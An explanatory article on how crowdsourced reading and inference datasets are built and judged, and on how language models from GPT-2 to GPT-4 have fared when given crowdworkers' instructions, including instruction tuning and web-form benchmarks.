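# Replacing crowdworkers with language models in the writing of reading and inference datasets

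## How crowdsourced reading and inference datasets are made and judged

A reading comprehension dataset is a collection of passages, questions about them and correct answers. An inference dataset is a collection of sentence pairs, each labeled to show whether the second sentence follows from the first. Researchers use both kinds to train language-processing programs and to measure how well those programs understand text. A dataset may hold a few thousand items or several hundred thousand, where an item is, for example, one question with its passage and answer. From about 2015, these items were usually written by crowdworkers, who follow a short page of instructions and earn a fee per small task on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific.

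Since 2020, researchers have also given such instructions to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write by predicting what comes next. Whether a model can do a crowdworker's job depends on the task, which varies widely between datasets.

### Three protocols

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) hired about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs and is described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three alternative captions. One had to be definitely true of the photo (entailment), one might be true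 (neutral), and one had to be definitely false (contradiction). The instructions gave one example, in which the caption was about two dogs running through a field and the sample answers said that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. The page also had an optional box for reporting problems and a link to a list of frequently asked questions, which grew as the work went on.

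*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) quotes another premise from SNLI: "Two women are hiking in the wilderness." SNLI's entailed hypothesis is "There are two women outdoors," which must be true because the wilderness is outdoors. Its contradictory hypothesis is "There are two women in the living room." An invented example of a neutral hypothesis is "The two women are sisters," which the premise neither supports nor rules out.

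The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same scene. If the second sentence could be about two other women in a living room, the label would be neutral. Bowman and colleagues chose photo captions largely to settle this point. They illustrate it with two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same boat.

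They then sent about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers each, eventually drawn from a closed group of about 30 whom they trusted. With the label from the pair's writer, each pair had five labels, and any label chosen at least three times became the official one. About 98% of the pairs received an official label, and 58% were unanimous. For 6.8%, the majority overruled the writer. Neutral pairs caused the most disagreement, which is unsurprising because "neutral" covers anything that might be true.

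The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed workers one paragraph at a time and asked them to spend about four minutes writing up to five questions on it. Workers typed each question and then highlighted the shortest stretch of the paragraph that answered it, called the answer span. For a passage on the weather, one question was "What causes precipitation to fall?" and its answer span was "gravity". A reminder above each paragraph encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words, and the page blocked copying and pasting. Workers also saw examples of good and bad questions, with reasons. They earned $9 an hour.

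Other workers read the same paragraphs and marked at least two more answers of their own for each question in the development and test sets, which are kept back from training. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one of these workers found no answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues reviewed 192 items themselves, and in 6.1% of them they found the item ambiguous or disagreed with the worker's answer.

NewsQA has 119,633 questions on 12,744 CNN articles. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, showed question writers only an article's headline and its highlights, the few summary points that CNN publishes with a story. Writers who cannot see the article cannot simply rephrase its sentences, and they have some reason to be curious about what it contains. Efrat and Levy (2020), in *The Turking Test*, reprint the instructions with small changes. Questions had to have short answers, which ruled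 out "why" questions and all "how" questions except those like "how many" or "how far". A second group of workers read the full article and highlighted an answer, marked the question as having none, or rejected it as nonsense. They disagreed on 43% of questions, and for these a third group picked the best of the proposed answers or rejected them all. Workers agreed on an answer span for 86% of the questions, agreed that 9.5% had no answer, and left 4.5% unsettled.

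Hiding the article seems to have had the intended effect. Trischler and colleagues sorted 1,000 questions from each dataset by the reasoning needed to answer them. About 34% of the NewsQA questions required inference or combining several sentences, against about 21% in SQuAD. News stories are also longer than SQuAD's paragraphs, which may explain part of the difference.

### Writing, answering and labelling

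These protocols contain three jobs that a model might take over. Writing means producing new text, such as a hypothesis or a question. Answering means supplying the answer to an existing question about a passage. Labelling means assigning existing text a label from a fixed list, such as the three NLI labels. In SNLI, one crowdworker writes a hypothesis to fit a given label, and other workers then label the result. A SQuAD worker both writes questions and answers them. In NewsQA, one group writes the questions, a second answers them, and a third chooses among the candidate answers, which is close to labelling.

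Success in one job is weak evidence of success in the others, and some of the jobs are easier to check. Researchers can compare a model's labels directly with the majority label from people. Answers are slightly harder to score, because "1996" and "in 1996" are both right but a strict comparison counts them as different. Writing has no single correct output. Hundreds of sentences would serve as a neutral hypothesis for the two hikers, so a model's sentence can be as good as the crowdworker's even if it is completely different. It can also be wrong even if it closely resembles the crowdworker's.

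### Pay, speed and repeated patterns

The most obvious reason to replace crowdworkers is money. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, aimed to pay at least $15 an hour, and each multiple-choice question cost them $1.75 before platform fees and checking. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, estimate that an NLI item takes at least one minute to write and 45 seconds to label, and they call these timings very optimistic. At $15 an hour, 500,000 such items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

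Instructions rarely work the first time, so dataset builders run pilots, read the results and revise the instructions. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) point out in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* that a model returns its items at once, so builders can revise the instructions as often as they are willing to read the results. Reading the items still takes as long as it did with crowdworkers.

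Researchers are also dissatisfied with what crowdworkers write. Workers paid a fixed fee per task earn more per hour by working faster, and the fastest method is to reuse a formula. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, inferred several such formulas from the wording of SNLI. A worker could write an entailed sentence by replacing "dog" with "animal" or dropping a few words from the caption, a neutral one by adding a purpose or a flattering adjective, and a contradiction by adding "not" or saying that everyone is asleep. Each formula produces a correct item in seconds. Nangia and colleagues describe a market in which many requesters do poor work themselves, so careful and creative writing goes unrewarded.

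Besides pay, the examples in the instructions appear to influence what workers write. SNLI's example contains the words "animals" and "outdoors" and a purpose clause about catching a stick, and all three are disproportionately common in the corpus under the same labels. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this effect in 14 other datasets. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the instruction examples and counted how many of the workers' items contained it. On average, 73% of the examples and about 61% of the items contained the pattern. In one set of questions about how long events last, all three examples used "how long", as did 88% of the collected questions.

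To check whether "how long" is simply how people ask about duration, Parmar and colleagues compared questions collected with and without examples for two of the datasets. The dominant pattern was substantially rarer without the examples. A model has no hourly wage to maximise, so replacing the worker removes that cause of repetition, but the examples stay if the builder pastes the same instructions into the model's prompt (the text it receives as input).

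### Criteria for a substitute

The most basic criterion is validity, the share of written items that follow the dataset's instructions and have the right answer. Someone who knows the instructions estimates it by checking a sample. If a worker or model offers a sentence as neutral but it follows from the premise, the item is invalid. Bowman and Dahl use the word more broadly, for whether a benchmark (a dataset that serves as a standard test) measures the skill it is meant to measure. A dataset can be valid in the first sense but not the second, since every item may be correct while the set as a whole tests very little.

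Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same judgement, often corrected for matches expected by chance. Bowman and Dahl distinguish disagreement caused by careless mistakes or unclear guidelines from honest differences of interpretation, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of US English would say no, though some regulators have argued that it does. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't show that the writer did poor work, and agreement can be high simply because the items are obvious.

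Difficulty is how often the models under test get the items wrong. This measure is meaningful only for items that people can answer reliably, so Nangia and colleagues report the gap between human and model accuracy. They randomly assigned workers to different protocols and tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the resulting questions. On questions where all annotators agreed, the gap was 7.0 percentage points for workers who had only the plain instructions and 13.9 points for workers who had gone through training and several rounds of expert feedback. Asking workers to explain their questions did not widen the gap on its own. The standard a crowdworker sets therefore depends on training and feedback, and a model that matches workers given only instructions may still fall well short of trained ones.

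An annotation artifact is a pattern in the wording that gives away the answer without the reasoning the item was meant to test. The usual check is to withhold part of each item. If a program that receives only the hypotheses can predict the labels much better than chance, the hypotheses contain clues. On SNLI, such a program was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for guessing. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any particular item incorrect. The problem is in the dataset as a whole, so a reviewer who reads items one by one can easily miss it.

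A small invented dataset makes the point:

| Premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is fixing a bicycle on the pavement. | The man is outdoors. | The man wants to ride to work. | The man is asleep. |
| Three children are building a sandcastle on a beach. | The children are outdoors. | The children want to win a prize. | The children are asleep. |
| A woman is playing the violin in a park. | The woman is outdoors. | The woman wants to earn money. | The woman is asleep. |

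All nine hypotheses are valid, and annotators would rarely disagree about them. Yet a program with three rules ("outdoors" means entailment, "want" means neutral, "asleep" means contradiction) would label all nine correctly without reading the premises. An item can also seem difficult only because its recorded answer is wrong. Suppose a passage reports that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed for repairs in 1968, the question asks when it closed, and the recorded answer is 1932. Every competent reader would answer 1968 and be marked wrong, so the item would look extremely difficult despite being worthless.

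The table also fails on variety, the range of words, constructions and kinds of reasoning that the items cover. Variety and artifacts overlap but are distinct. If every hypothesis under all three labels began with "The man", the set would be monotonous, but the opening wouldn't reveal the label. Bowman and Dahl ask that test items reflect the full range of language in the domain the benchmark covers. They complain that existing crowdsourced sets rely heavily on repetitive, easy cases, so the human-written original often sets a low standard for variety.

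The last criterion, for datasets meant to compare models, is whether models rank in the same order on the replacement as on the human dataset. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. If four models rank A, B, C, D on the human dataset and A, C, B, D on the replacement, five of the six pairs keep their order and one swaps, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give a tau of 1. A replacement can have a tau of 1 even if every model scores ten points higher on it than on the human dataset. It would then be fine for choosing between models but misleading about how good any of them is.

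Easy datasets also eventually rank models less reliably, because the differences between the models' scores become too small to detect. According to Bowman and Dahl, confirming an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as confirming one from 80% to 81%.

### Training data and test data

How strictly to apply these criteria depends on whether the items are for training or testing. Dataset builders have long checked test items more thoroughly. Bowman and colleagues had annotators relabel every pair in SNLI's development and test sets but only a small part of its 550,000 training pairs. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected extra answers only for SQuAD's development and test sets.

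Models can learn well from training data that contains many errors. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on data in which wrong labels far outnumbered right ones. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy stayed above 90% after they had added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correct one. Random errors largely cancel out, while correct labels reinforce the same pattern, so a model can still learn that pattern, though it needs a larger training set. The effect may differ in degree for reading, but this reasoning is not specific to images.

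Training data tolerates scattered mistakes much better than artifacts, which bias a model in the same direction every time. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on items that followed the pattern in the crowdworkers' instructions, then tested them on items with and without it. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage, the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8 when the pattern was absent. Across the datasets they tried, the drop was smaller for larger models.

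Errors in test data do not average out, because models are scored against the recorded answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 50 of which have a wrong answer on record, and no model happens to give those wrong answers. A model that is truly right 90% of the time misses 95 of the 950 sound items and is marked down on the 50 bad ones. About a third of its 145 recorded errors are therefore spurious, meaning correct answers marked wrong. A model that is truly right 98% of the time misses only 19 sound items, so nearly three quarters of its 69 recorded errors are spurious, and the same flaws thus do more harm as models improve. Gill and colleagues accordingly accept that imperfect synthetic data may help in training but call it unacceptable for benchmarking.

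Work on image benchmarks shows that label errors can lower measured accuracy in practice. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports results for 103 models on a deliberately hard image test. About half of the best model's errors were on images that had no correct answer on record, and accepting corrected labels as well raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. The ranking of the models changed much less, with a tau of 0.90 between the original and corrected orders. An earlier study of ten widely used test sets, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), put the average error rate at 3.3% or more and found that correcting the labels left the rankings unchanged. Rankings are probably this stable only when errors are fairly rare. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites evidence that a significant error rate can lead people to choose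 the weaker model.

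## GPT-2 given the instructions for SNLI, SQuAD and NewsQA

In 2020, Efrat and Levy put GPT-2 in the place of the crowdworkers who had written SNLI, SQuAD and NewsQA. They named the experiment after "turkers", a nickname for Mechanical Turk workers. GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It almost never produced a usable item, even under generous scoring. Efrat and Levy had asked OpenAI for access to the much larger GPT-3 in June 2020 but were still waiting when they wrote up the results.

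### From a web page to a prompt

Each input combined a fixed template containing the task's instructions with a text that changed from item to item. The text was a photo caption for SNLI, a Wikipedia paragraph for SQuAD, and an article's highlights for NewsQA. GPT-2 then generated a continuation of the input.

Crowdworkers used web pages with boxes and buttons. SQuAD's page, for example, had an empty box marked "Ask a question here" and a button for selecting the answer. A plain-text prompt has neither, so Efrat and Levy ended each template with a line asking for the output. NewsQA's template ended with "Write questions about them:", and the other two with longer requests that referred back to the instructions. Without these lines, GPT-2 scored 0% on all three tasks.

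Efrat and Levy meant to give the model the same information as the human annotators. They also tried different wordings on a small set of texts and kept the version that worked best. The SNLI prompt stayed close to the page that workers had seen, apart from the closing request. The SQuAD prompt differed more and gave the model less information than the workers had. It left out the advice to spend four minutes on a paragraph and contained no examples, although SQuAD's workers had seen good and bad questions with reasons. It also replaced the instruction to highlight an answer with a rule that a stretch of the passage must answer each question.

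For each task, they generated 500 outputs, five for each of 100 texts. They picked texts that people had found easy to work with: SNLI captions for which all five annotators had agreed on the label of every hypothesis, SQuAD paragraphs with at least five questions each, and NewsQA highlights with at least six answerable questions each.

The five outputs for a text differed because a program drew each next word partly at random. This method, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likely next words whose probabilities add up to a threshold, here 90%, and draws from that set. The alternative, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely word, so it gives the same output every time.

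Ten English-speaking college graduates judged the outputs. They agreed 98% of the time on a sample from all three tasks, but high agreement is expected when judges reject nearly everything. They accepted 1.6% of outputs across the three tasks, and two people who each accepted 1.6% at random would agree about 97% of the time. The low scores hardly depend on the agreement rate, though, since most of the outputs were clearly unacceptable.

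### Lenient scoring

Efrat and Levy relaxed the scoring in several ways, each of which could only help the model.

Under the prefix rule, an output passed if it began with a valid answer, whatever followed. GPT-2 rarely generated the signal that ends a text, so it tended to keep writing after completing an answer. If it wrote good questions about Pi Day and then added a remark about the importance of pi in mathematics, the judges ignored the remark. Under the introduction rule, the model could open with a phrase such as "Here are questions about the highlights:" without losing credit.

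Efrat and Levy generated text with both decoding methods and reported whichever scored higher on each task. Choosing after seeing the results normally overstates a system's performance, because part of the difference in scores may be luck. Here it meant reporting a few successes instead of none, since greedy decoding scored 0% on all three writing tasks in preliminary runs.

They also required GPT-2 to write less. For SNLI, the output passed if its first three sentences could serve as an entailment, a neutral hypothesis and a contradiction, in any order and without labels. For SQuAD, the prompt asked for five questions, but the judges required only three, and GPT-2 did not have to supply answers.

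A strict test could have failed GPT-2 for reasons unrelated to the writing, such as not stopping in time or putting the contradiction first. Under the relaxed rules, an output was rejected only if its opening contained no acceptable set of sentences or questions. Relaxing the rules also meant that the few outputs that passed were not finished dataset items, because someone would still have had to label the SNLI hypotheses and find the SQuAD answers.

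### Accuracy and form consistency

Out of 500 GPT-2 outputs per task, the judges accepted two for SNLI (0.4%), one for SQuAD (0.2%) and 21 for NewsQA (4.2%). Dataset builders who use weak models often generate several candidates and keep the best, but this would not have solved the problem here, because even a perfect filter would have found valid SNLI hypotheses for at most two of the 100 captions and a valid set of NewsQA questions for at most 21 of the 100 articles.

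Efrat and Levy then checked whether the output at least looked like an answer to this kind of task. They called an output form consistent if it would have been correct for some other possible text. In their example, the caption describes five children playing a video game. GPT-2's first sentence was "A man walking", its second was "A man wearing a blue hat is walking", and its third had a man sitting on a bench. None of these sentences is about the children, so the output is incorrect. It is still form consistent, because if the caption had been "A man wearing a hat is walking", the three sentences would have been an entailment, a neutral hypothesis (the hat might be blue) and a contradiction.

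In random samples of 50 GPT-2 outputs per task, six were form consistent for SNLI (12%), three for SQuAD (6%) and eleven for NewsQA (22%). With samples this small, the gap between SNLI and SQuAD could easily be chance, but the rates are clearly low. About nine in ten SNLI outputs would have been wrong for any caption, and 78% of the NewsQA outputs did not fit any reasonable news article. GPT-2's main problem was thus that most of its outputs were not hypotheses or questions of the required kind, rather than that it misread particular captions or articles.

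### What GPT-2 wrote instead

Efrat and Levy read 150 outputs from each task to see what the failures had in common. Some outputs had more than one kind of error.

One common failure was to continue the text. Given a list of news highlights about an app for dissecting a virtual cadaver, GPT-2 added further highlights about the app. This happened in 24% of NewsQA outputs and 17% of SNLI outputs but only 3% of SQuAD outputs, and more often when the text was short. In 19% of SNLI outputs, GPT-2 continued the instructions instead, writing more advice about captions and another "Example". Both are reasonable behaviour for a program trained to predict the next words of a document, since a page of instructions is quite likely to continue with more instructions.

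SQuAD outputs more often took the form of questions, but in 38% of outputs every question was either general enough to suit any passage (23%) or unrelated to the paragraph (15%). For a paragraph on a museum's gold and silver objects, GPT-2 produced questions about whether the passage was interesting and whether it was organized. The same problem appeared in 9% of NewsQA outputs.

GPT-2 also made errors by borrowing from the worked examples in the instructions. The example in NewsQA's template used highlights about Sarah Palin and John McCain. When the real highlights were about an auction that included a rhinestone-studded glove, one output was a question about whether the item fitted Palin's personality. For an SNLI caption about a woman holding a pink cellphone, GPT-2 repeated the caption and then copied the example's sentences about puppies chasing a stick and animals outdoors. About 11%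 of SNLI outputs and 6% of NewsQA outputs borrowed from the example like this, and all of them were wrong. Word patterns in SNLI suggest that crowdworkers also borrowed from the examples in their instructions, but they adapted what they borrowed to the caption they were given.

Of the NewsQA outputs, 49% contained at least one "why" or "how" question, which the instructions prohibited. A writer can follow this rule without understanding the article, just by avoiding certain opening words, so the difficulty of the reading is unlikely to explain the failure.

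### Simpler tasks

Writing dataset items takes some creativity and the prompts were long, so Efrat and Levy gave GPT-2 much shorter instructions that required no creativity. They first told it to list all the nouns in a sentence. They used 100 sentences from the diagnostic part of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and GPT-2 produced the full list for nine, mostly short ones.

The second task added a two-part condition, such as listing only the plural nouns that start with a vowel, or only the nouns that start with a lowercase consonant. Accuracy fell to 3.5% on 689 inputs. No condition was significantly harder than the others, so the difficulty seems to come from having any condition at all, much as with the ban on "why" questions.

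The last two tasks were to write the *n*th word or the *n*th letter of a sentence, which one line of code can do. GPT-2 was right 2.0% of the time on words and 1.3% on letters. Always answering "the" would have scored 6.4% on the word task, and always answering "e" would have scored 13.8% on the letter task. The letter task is perhaps unfair, because GPT-2 receives text in chunks that are often whole words and usually does not get the letters separately, but this does not explain its low score on the word task.

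In 46% of the word outputs and 59% of the letter outputs, GPT-2 simply repeated the sentence or the instructions. The pattern of repetition also differed between the two prompts, although they were almost identical and a crowdworker would barely notice the difference. In samples of 50 repetitive outputs from each task, 96% of the letter outputs began with the given sentence and none of the word outputs did.

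These results rule out the length of the instructions as the main cause of GPT-2's failures on the dataset tasks. They also rule out the need for invention as the main cause, since GPT-2 failed just as thoroughly on tasks that required none.

### Whether open-ended tasks favour the model

Efrat and Levy also tried to explain why GPT-2 did so much better on NewsQA than on SQuAD, when both tasks involve writing questions about a text. NewsQA's template had an example and SQuAD's had none, but they set this explanation aside because SNLI's template also had examples and GPT-2 did no better on SNLI than on SQuAD. They thought it more likely that open-ended tasks suit language models. A SQuAD question must have its answer in the paragraph, whereas a NewsQA question only has to be reasonable and on topic.

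Their own scores offer little support for this explanation. The table lists all seven tasks by accuracy, with the counts for the last three diagnostic tasks calculated from the percentages.

| Task | Acceptable outputs per input | Correct outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all nouns | One | 9 of 100 | 9.0% |
| NewsQA questions | Many | 21 of 500 | 4.2% |
| List nouns that meet a condition | One | 24 of 689 | 3.5% |
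| Write the *n*th word | One | 17 of 832 | 2.0% |
| Write the *n*th letter | One | 11 of 832 | 1.3% |
| SNLI hypotheses | Many | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |
| SQuAD questions | Many | 1 of 500 | 0.2% |

The results don't suggest that open-ended tasks favoured GPT-2. Of the three writing tasks, one ranked second and the other two ranked last. Listing nouns, which has a single correct answer, ranked first. Nine successes are too few to prove that listing nouns was easier than NewsQA, and the two tasks used different decoding methods, but the comparison gives no evidence that NewsQA was easier.

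The explanation that Efrat and Levy set aside deserves more credit than they gave it. NewsQA's template gives a complete example, a set of highlights followed by a list of questions, and then presents new highlights, so GPT-2 has a pattern to continue. SNLI's template also has examples, but it scatters them through the instructions, one under each type of caption, and never shows three finished hypotheses together. The two templates therefore differ in the respect that would matter most to GPT-2. Efrat and Levy did not run a proper test, which would add a complete example to the SQuAD prompt and leave everything else unchanged.

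The number of requirements probably matters as well. An SNLI output must contain three sentences, each with a different relation to the caption, and it fails if any one of them is bad. Adding a two-part condition to the noun task cut accuracy by more than half, even though the lists became shorter.

### Training on crowdsourcing instructions

Efrat and Levy suggested that a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might pass their test. They also raised a more pessimistic possibility, taken from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, that a model might need some connection to the world beyond text before it could follow instructions at all.

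GPT-2 had learned only to predict the next word of ordinary documents. That training does not reward following the instructions in a document over continuing its text. Instruction tuning addresses this with further training on many written instructions, each paired with a good response, which adjusts the model's parameters to make such responses more likely. The aim is for the model to then follow instructions that were not among the training examples.

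Some of the first training material of this kind came from crowdsourcing. For *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2022) asked the creators of nine datasets, mostly question-answering ones, for the instruction pages their crowdworkers had seen. One page often covered several jobs, so they split the pages into single steps. QASC, a set of science questions, took seven steps to build, including writing a fact, combining facts, writing a question and writing wrong answers. The resulting collection, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 worked examples.

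They also rewrote each set of instructions into the same parts: a title, a definition, things to avoid, points to emphasise, good and bad examples with reasons, and a one-line prompt. One task is to write questions about how long an event lasts. The good example turns a sentence about Jack playing basketball after school into "How long did Jack play basketball?" The bad example is a question about how long a boy did his homework, written for a sentence that already includes the answer, two hours. New human annotators who followed the rewritten instructions were right more than 96% of the time, so the instructions were clear enough for people.

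Mishra and colleagues trained BART, a 2019 model with 140 million parameters (less than a tenth of GPT-2's), on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much of an output's wording matches a reference answer in the same order. BART scored 13 when given only the inputs and 32 when also given the instructions. Training on more tasks helped only the version that had the instructions. Separate BART models, each trained on one task's own data, averaged 66.

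The gain from instructions depended heavily on training on similar tasks. When Mishra and colleagues left out one question-writing task and trained on everything else, adding instructions raised the score on that task from 20 to 56. When they left out all the question-writing tasks, the score on those tasks rose only from 6 to 17, so training a model to label and answer evidently did little to teach it to write questions.

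ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of a question's quality. Nearly half of the errors that Mishra and colleagues examined on QASC's question-writing task were vague or nonsensical questions. From the fact that graduations are used for measuring the volume of substances, BART wrote "How many substances are there in volume?" This is closer to the right form, in Efrat and Levy's terms, than most of GPT-2's outputs, but it would be useless in a dataset.

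Removing the bad examples from the instructions raised BART's score from 32 to 35 and raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 24 to 44. That version already had some training on instructions, but none on these tasks. Mishra and colleagues emphasise that their small model beat one more than a thousand times its size, but this is true only with the bad examples included. Without them, GPT-3 scored higher. Bad examples warn crowdworkers what to avoid, but these models seem to have partly copied them, as GPT-2 copied the Palin questions.

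### Larger collections and human feedback

Within months, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much bigger collection of 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors, who used the original crowdsourcing instructions where they could. Its comparison of two versions of the same model gives a fairly clean measure of what instruction tuning adds. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, scored 30.2 on 119 unseen English tasks, barely better than the 28.5 scored by copying the answer from an example in the prompt. After training on 757 other tasks, T5 scored 62.0. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, scored 45.0.

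Wang and colleagues found that scores kept rising as they added tasks, but stopped improving after about 64 cases per task. T0, another tuned version of T5, reached only 32.3, and they suspect this was because it had trained on prompts in a different style. If so, a model that has learned to follow one style of instruction will not necessarily follow the instructions on a crowdsourcing page.

OpenAI used a different method to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good responses to a wide range of requests. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these responses. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same request. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained GPT-3 further to produce outputs that the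 second model rated highly.

The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 has, to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They also found that the tuned models kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, more often. In one example, GPT-3 makes the same mistake as GPT-2. The prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote a story. The example shows that a hundredfold increase in size had not eliminated the mistake, though not how common it was, since Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt as an illustration.

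Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on two public collections made up largely of existing language datasets, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of both resulting models nearly 80% of the time. They point out that such collections lean towards tasks with easily checked answers, like classification and question answering, whereas more than half of what their customers wanted was open-ended writing or brainstorming. This fits the BART result, where training on other tasks carried over poorly to writing questions.

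InstructGPT did worse when a request combined several explicit constraints, as crowdsourcing instructions usually do. The feedback training also made it worse at answering questions from SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues narrowed the gap by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on both datasets.

### How much of the change is due to instruction tuning

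None of these studies repeated the Turking Test, so the evidence that instruction tuning was the cause is indirect. The most relevant evidence comes from *LaMini-LM* (Wu, Waheed and colleagues, 2023), which tuned GPT-2 itself, in its 1.5-billion-parameter version, on 2.58 million instructions with responses written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's average score on 15 language tests rose from 53.0% to 63.0%. Its score on MultiNLI, which uses the same three labels as SNLI, rose from 36.5%, close to chance, to 67.5%.

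The same model could therefore do much better after tuning, without added parameters. This is limited evidence about the Turking Test, however. Wu and colleagues drew many of their training prompts from collections of standard language tasks, so the tuned GPT-2 may already have been trained on some of the tested tasks. Choosing a label for a pair of sentences is also a different task from writing the second sentence. When people rated the models' responses to everyday requests, Wu and colleagues' tuned models remained well behind GPT-3.5 Turbo.

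Model size also affects how well models follow instructions, sometimes more than tuning does. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a test in which models had to remove offensive words from a sentence after receiving feedback about them. With about 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-3 succeeded 1.1% of the time and InstructGPT 2.5%. With 175 billion, GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and InstructGPT 35.6%. Tuning made almost no difference at either size. Picking out the *n*th word is a similarly mechanical operation, so GPT-2 might have kept failing at it even after tuning.

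Most likely, instruction tuning fixed the failures of form, in which GPT-2 continued the text of the instructions instead of following them, while larger size and better general training did more to improve the content. InstructGPT and the tuned T5 learned to follow many new instructions from text alone, so the pessimistic possibility has not held up. When researchers gave SNLI's own instructions to later models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, the models produced hypotheses, and the researchers could study their quality.

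### The original task pages

Efrat and Levy had to turn web pages into plain text. Xu, Kordi and colleagues (2024), in *Tur[k]ingBench*, used web pages with their tables, colours, pictures, boxes and buttons intact. Their benchmark has 158 tasks from Mechanical Turk, most of which the researchers and their collaborators had run with real workers. The average page has 15.6 fields to fill in and is 16,800 tokens long, tokens being the chunks of text that a model reads. The tasks include paraphrasing, judging entailment, checking facts and describing images.

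A model can receive the page's code, a screenshot or both. It responds with commands such as ticking a box, choosing from a menu or typing into a field, and a program carries them out in a browser. Xu and colleagues made the job somewhat easier by telling the models which fields to fill in. They also set aside 17 tasks that needed more complicated actions. They ran the models on about 400 pages with roughly 6,000 fields.

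The score depends on the type of field. For fields with a single choice, the model's choice must match that of the majority of crowdworkers. For sets of checkboxes, the score is the overlap between the model's selection and the recorded one. For written text, it is the similarity in wording between the model's answer and the closest answer from a crowdworker. A program that does nothing scores 7.8%, because some fields should be left unchanged, for instance when a sentence needs no correction.

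The best result was 41.7%, from a version of GPT-4 that received screenshots, the full code of the page and seven demonstrations. GPT-4 scored 39.3% without the screenshots. It scored only 21.3% when given just the few lines of code around each field, perhaps because those lines often leave out the instructions, which are usually at the top of the page. The first few demonstrations helped a great deal. With the full code and no screenshots, GPT-4's score rose from 18.7% with one demonstration to 35.7% with three. Some of that gain may come from learning how to issue the commands, which crowdworkers don't have to learn. The best open model, Qwen2, scored 34.1%.

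Xu and colleagues describe these scores as far below the ceiling of 100%, but that ceiling comes from a program that replays the crowdworkers' recorded answers. A new worker would not reach it, because written answers lose marks when their wording differs from the recorded ones. This matters most for text fields, where one GPT-4 model scored only 16.4% on short fields and 15.5% on long ones, compared with 73.3% on checkboxes. Writing may well be harder for the model, but part of the gap must come from the scoring method.

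A manual check supports the same conclusion. One of the researchers read 134 responses from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles both text and images, and agreed with 80 of them, or 60%. That is well above any of the automatic scores, but the check relied on a single reader, covered only one page from each of 16 tasks, and left out ten responses that the scoring program could not read. Some of the errors were real failures to do the writing. When a task asked for both correct and incorrect answers to a question, GPT-4o sometimes left the placeholder "//incorrect options//" in place of the wrong answers. GPT-2 would probably not have put its text in the right field, but a dataset builder could not use either output.

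These scores are also old. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-4 in January 2024 and GPT-4o that August, and programs that operate web pages and office software have improved a lot since. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models released between 2023 and 2026 on simulated office tasks, such as updating customer records and scheduling meetings, and found that completion had roughly doubled since 2024. On WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on real websites that includes filling in forms, Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* list a system built on Anthropic's Fable 5 at 99.19%. On a harder test, *EverydayBench* (2026), the best of 23 systems passed 54.55% of 77 everyday jobs on the live web. Operating a crowdsourcing page is therefore probably a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2024. None of these three tests involves writing questions or hypotheses for a dataset, so they don't measure how well models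 write them.

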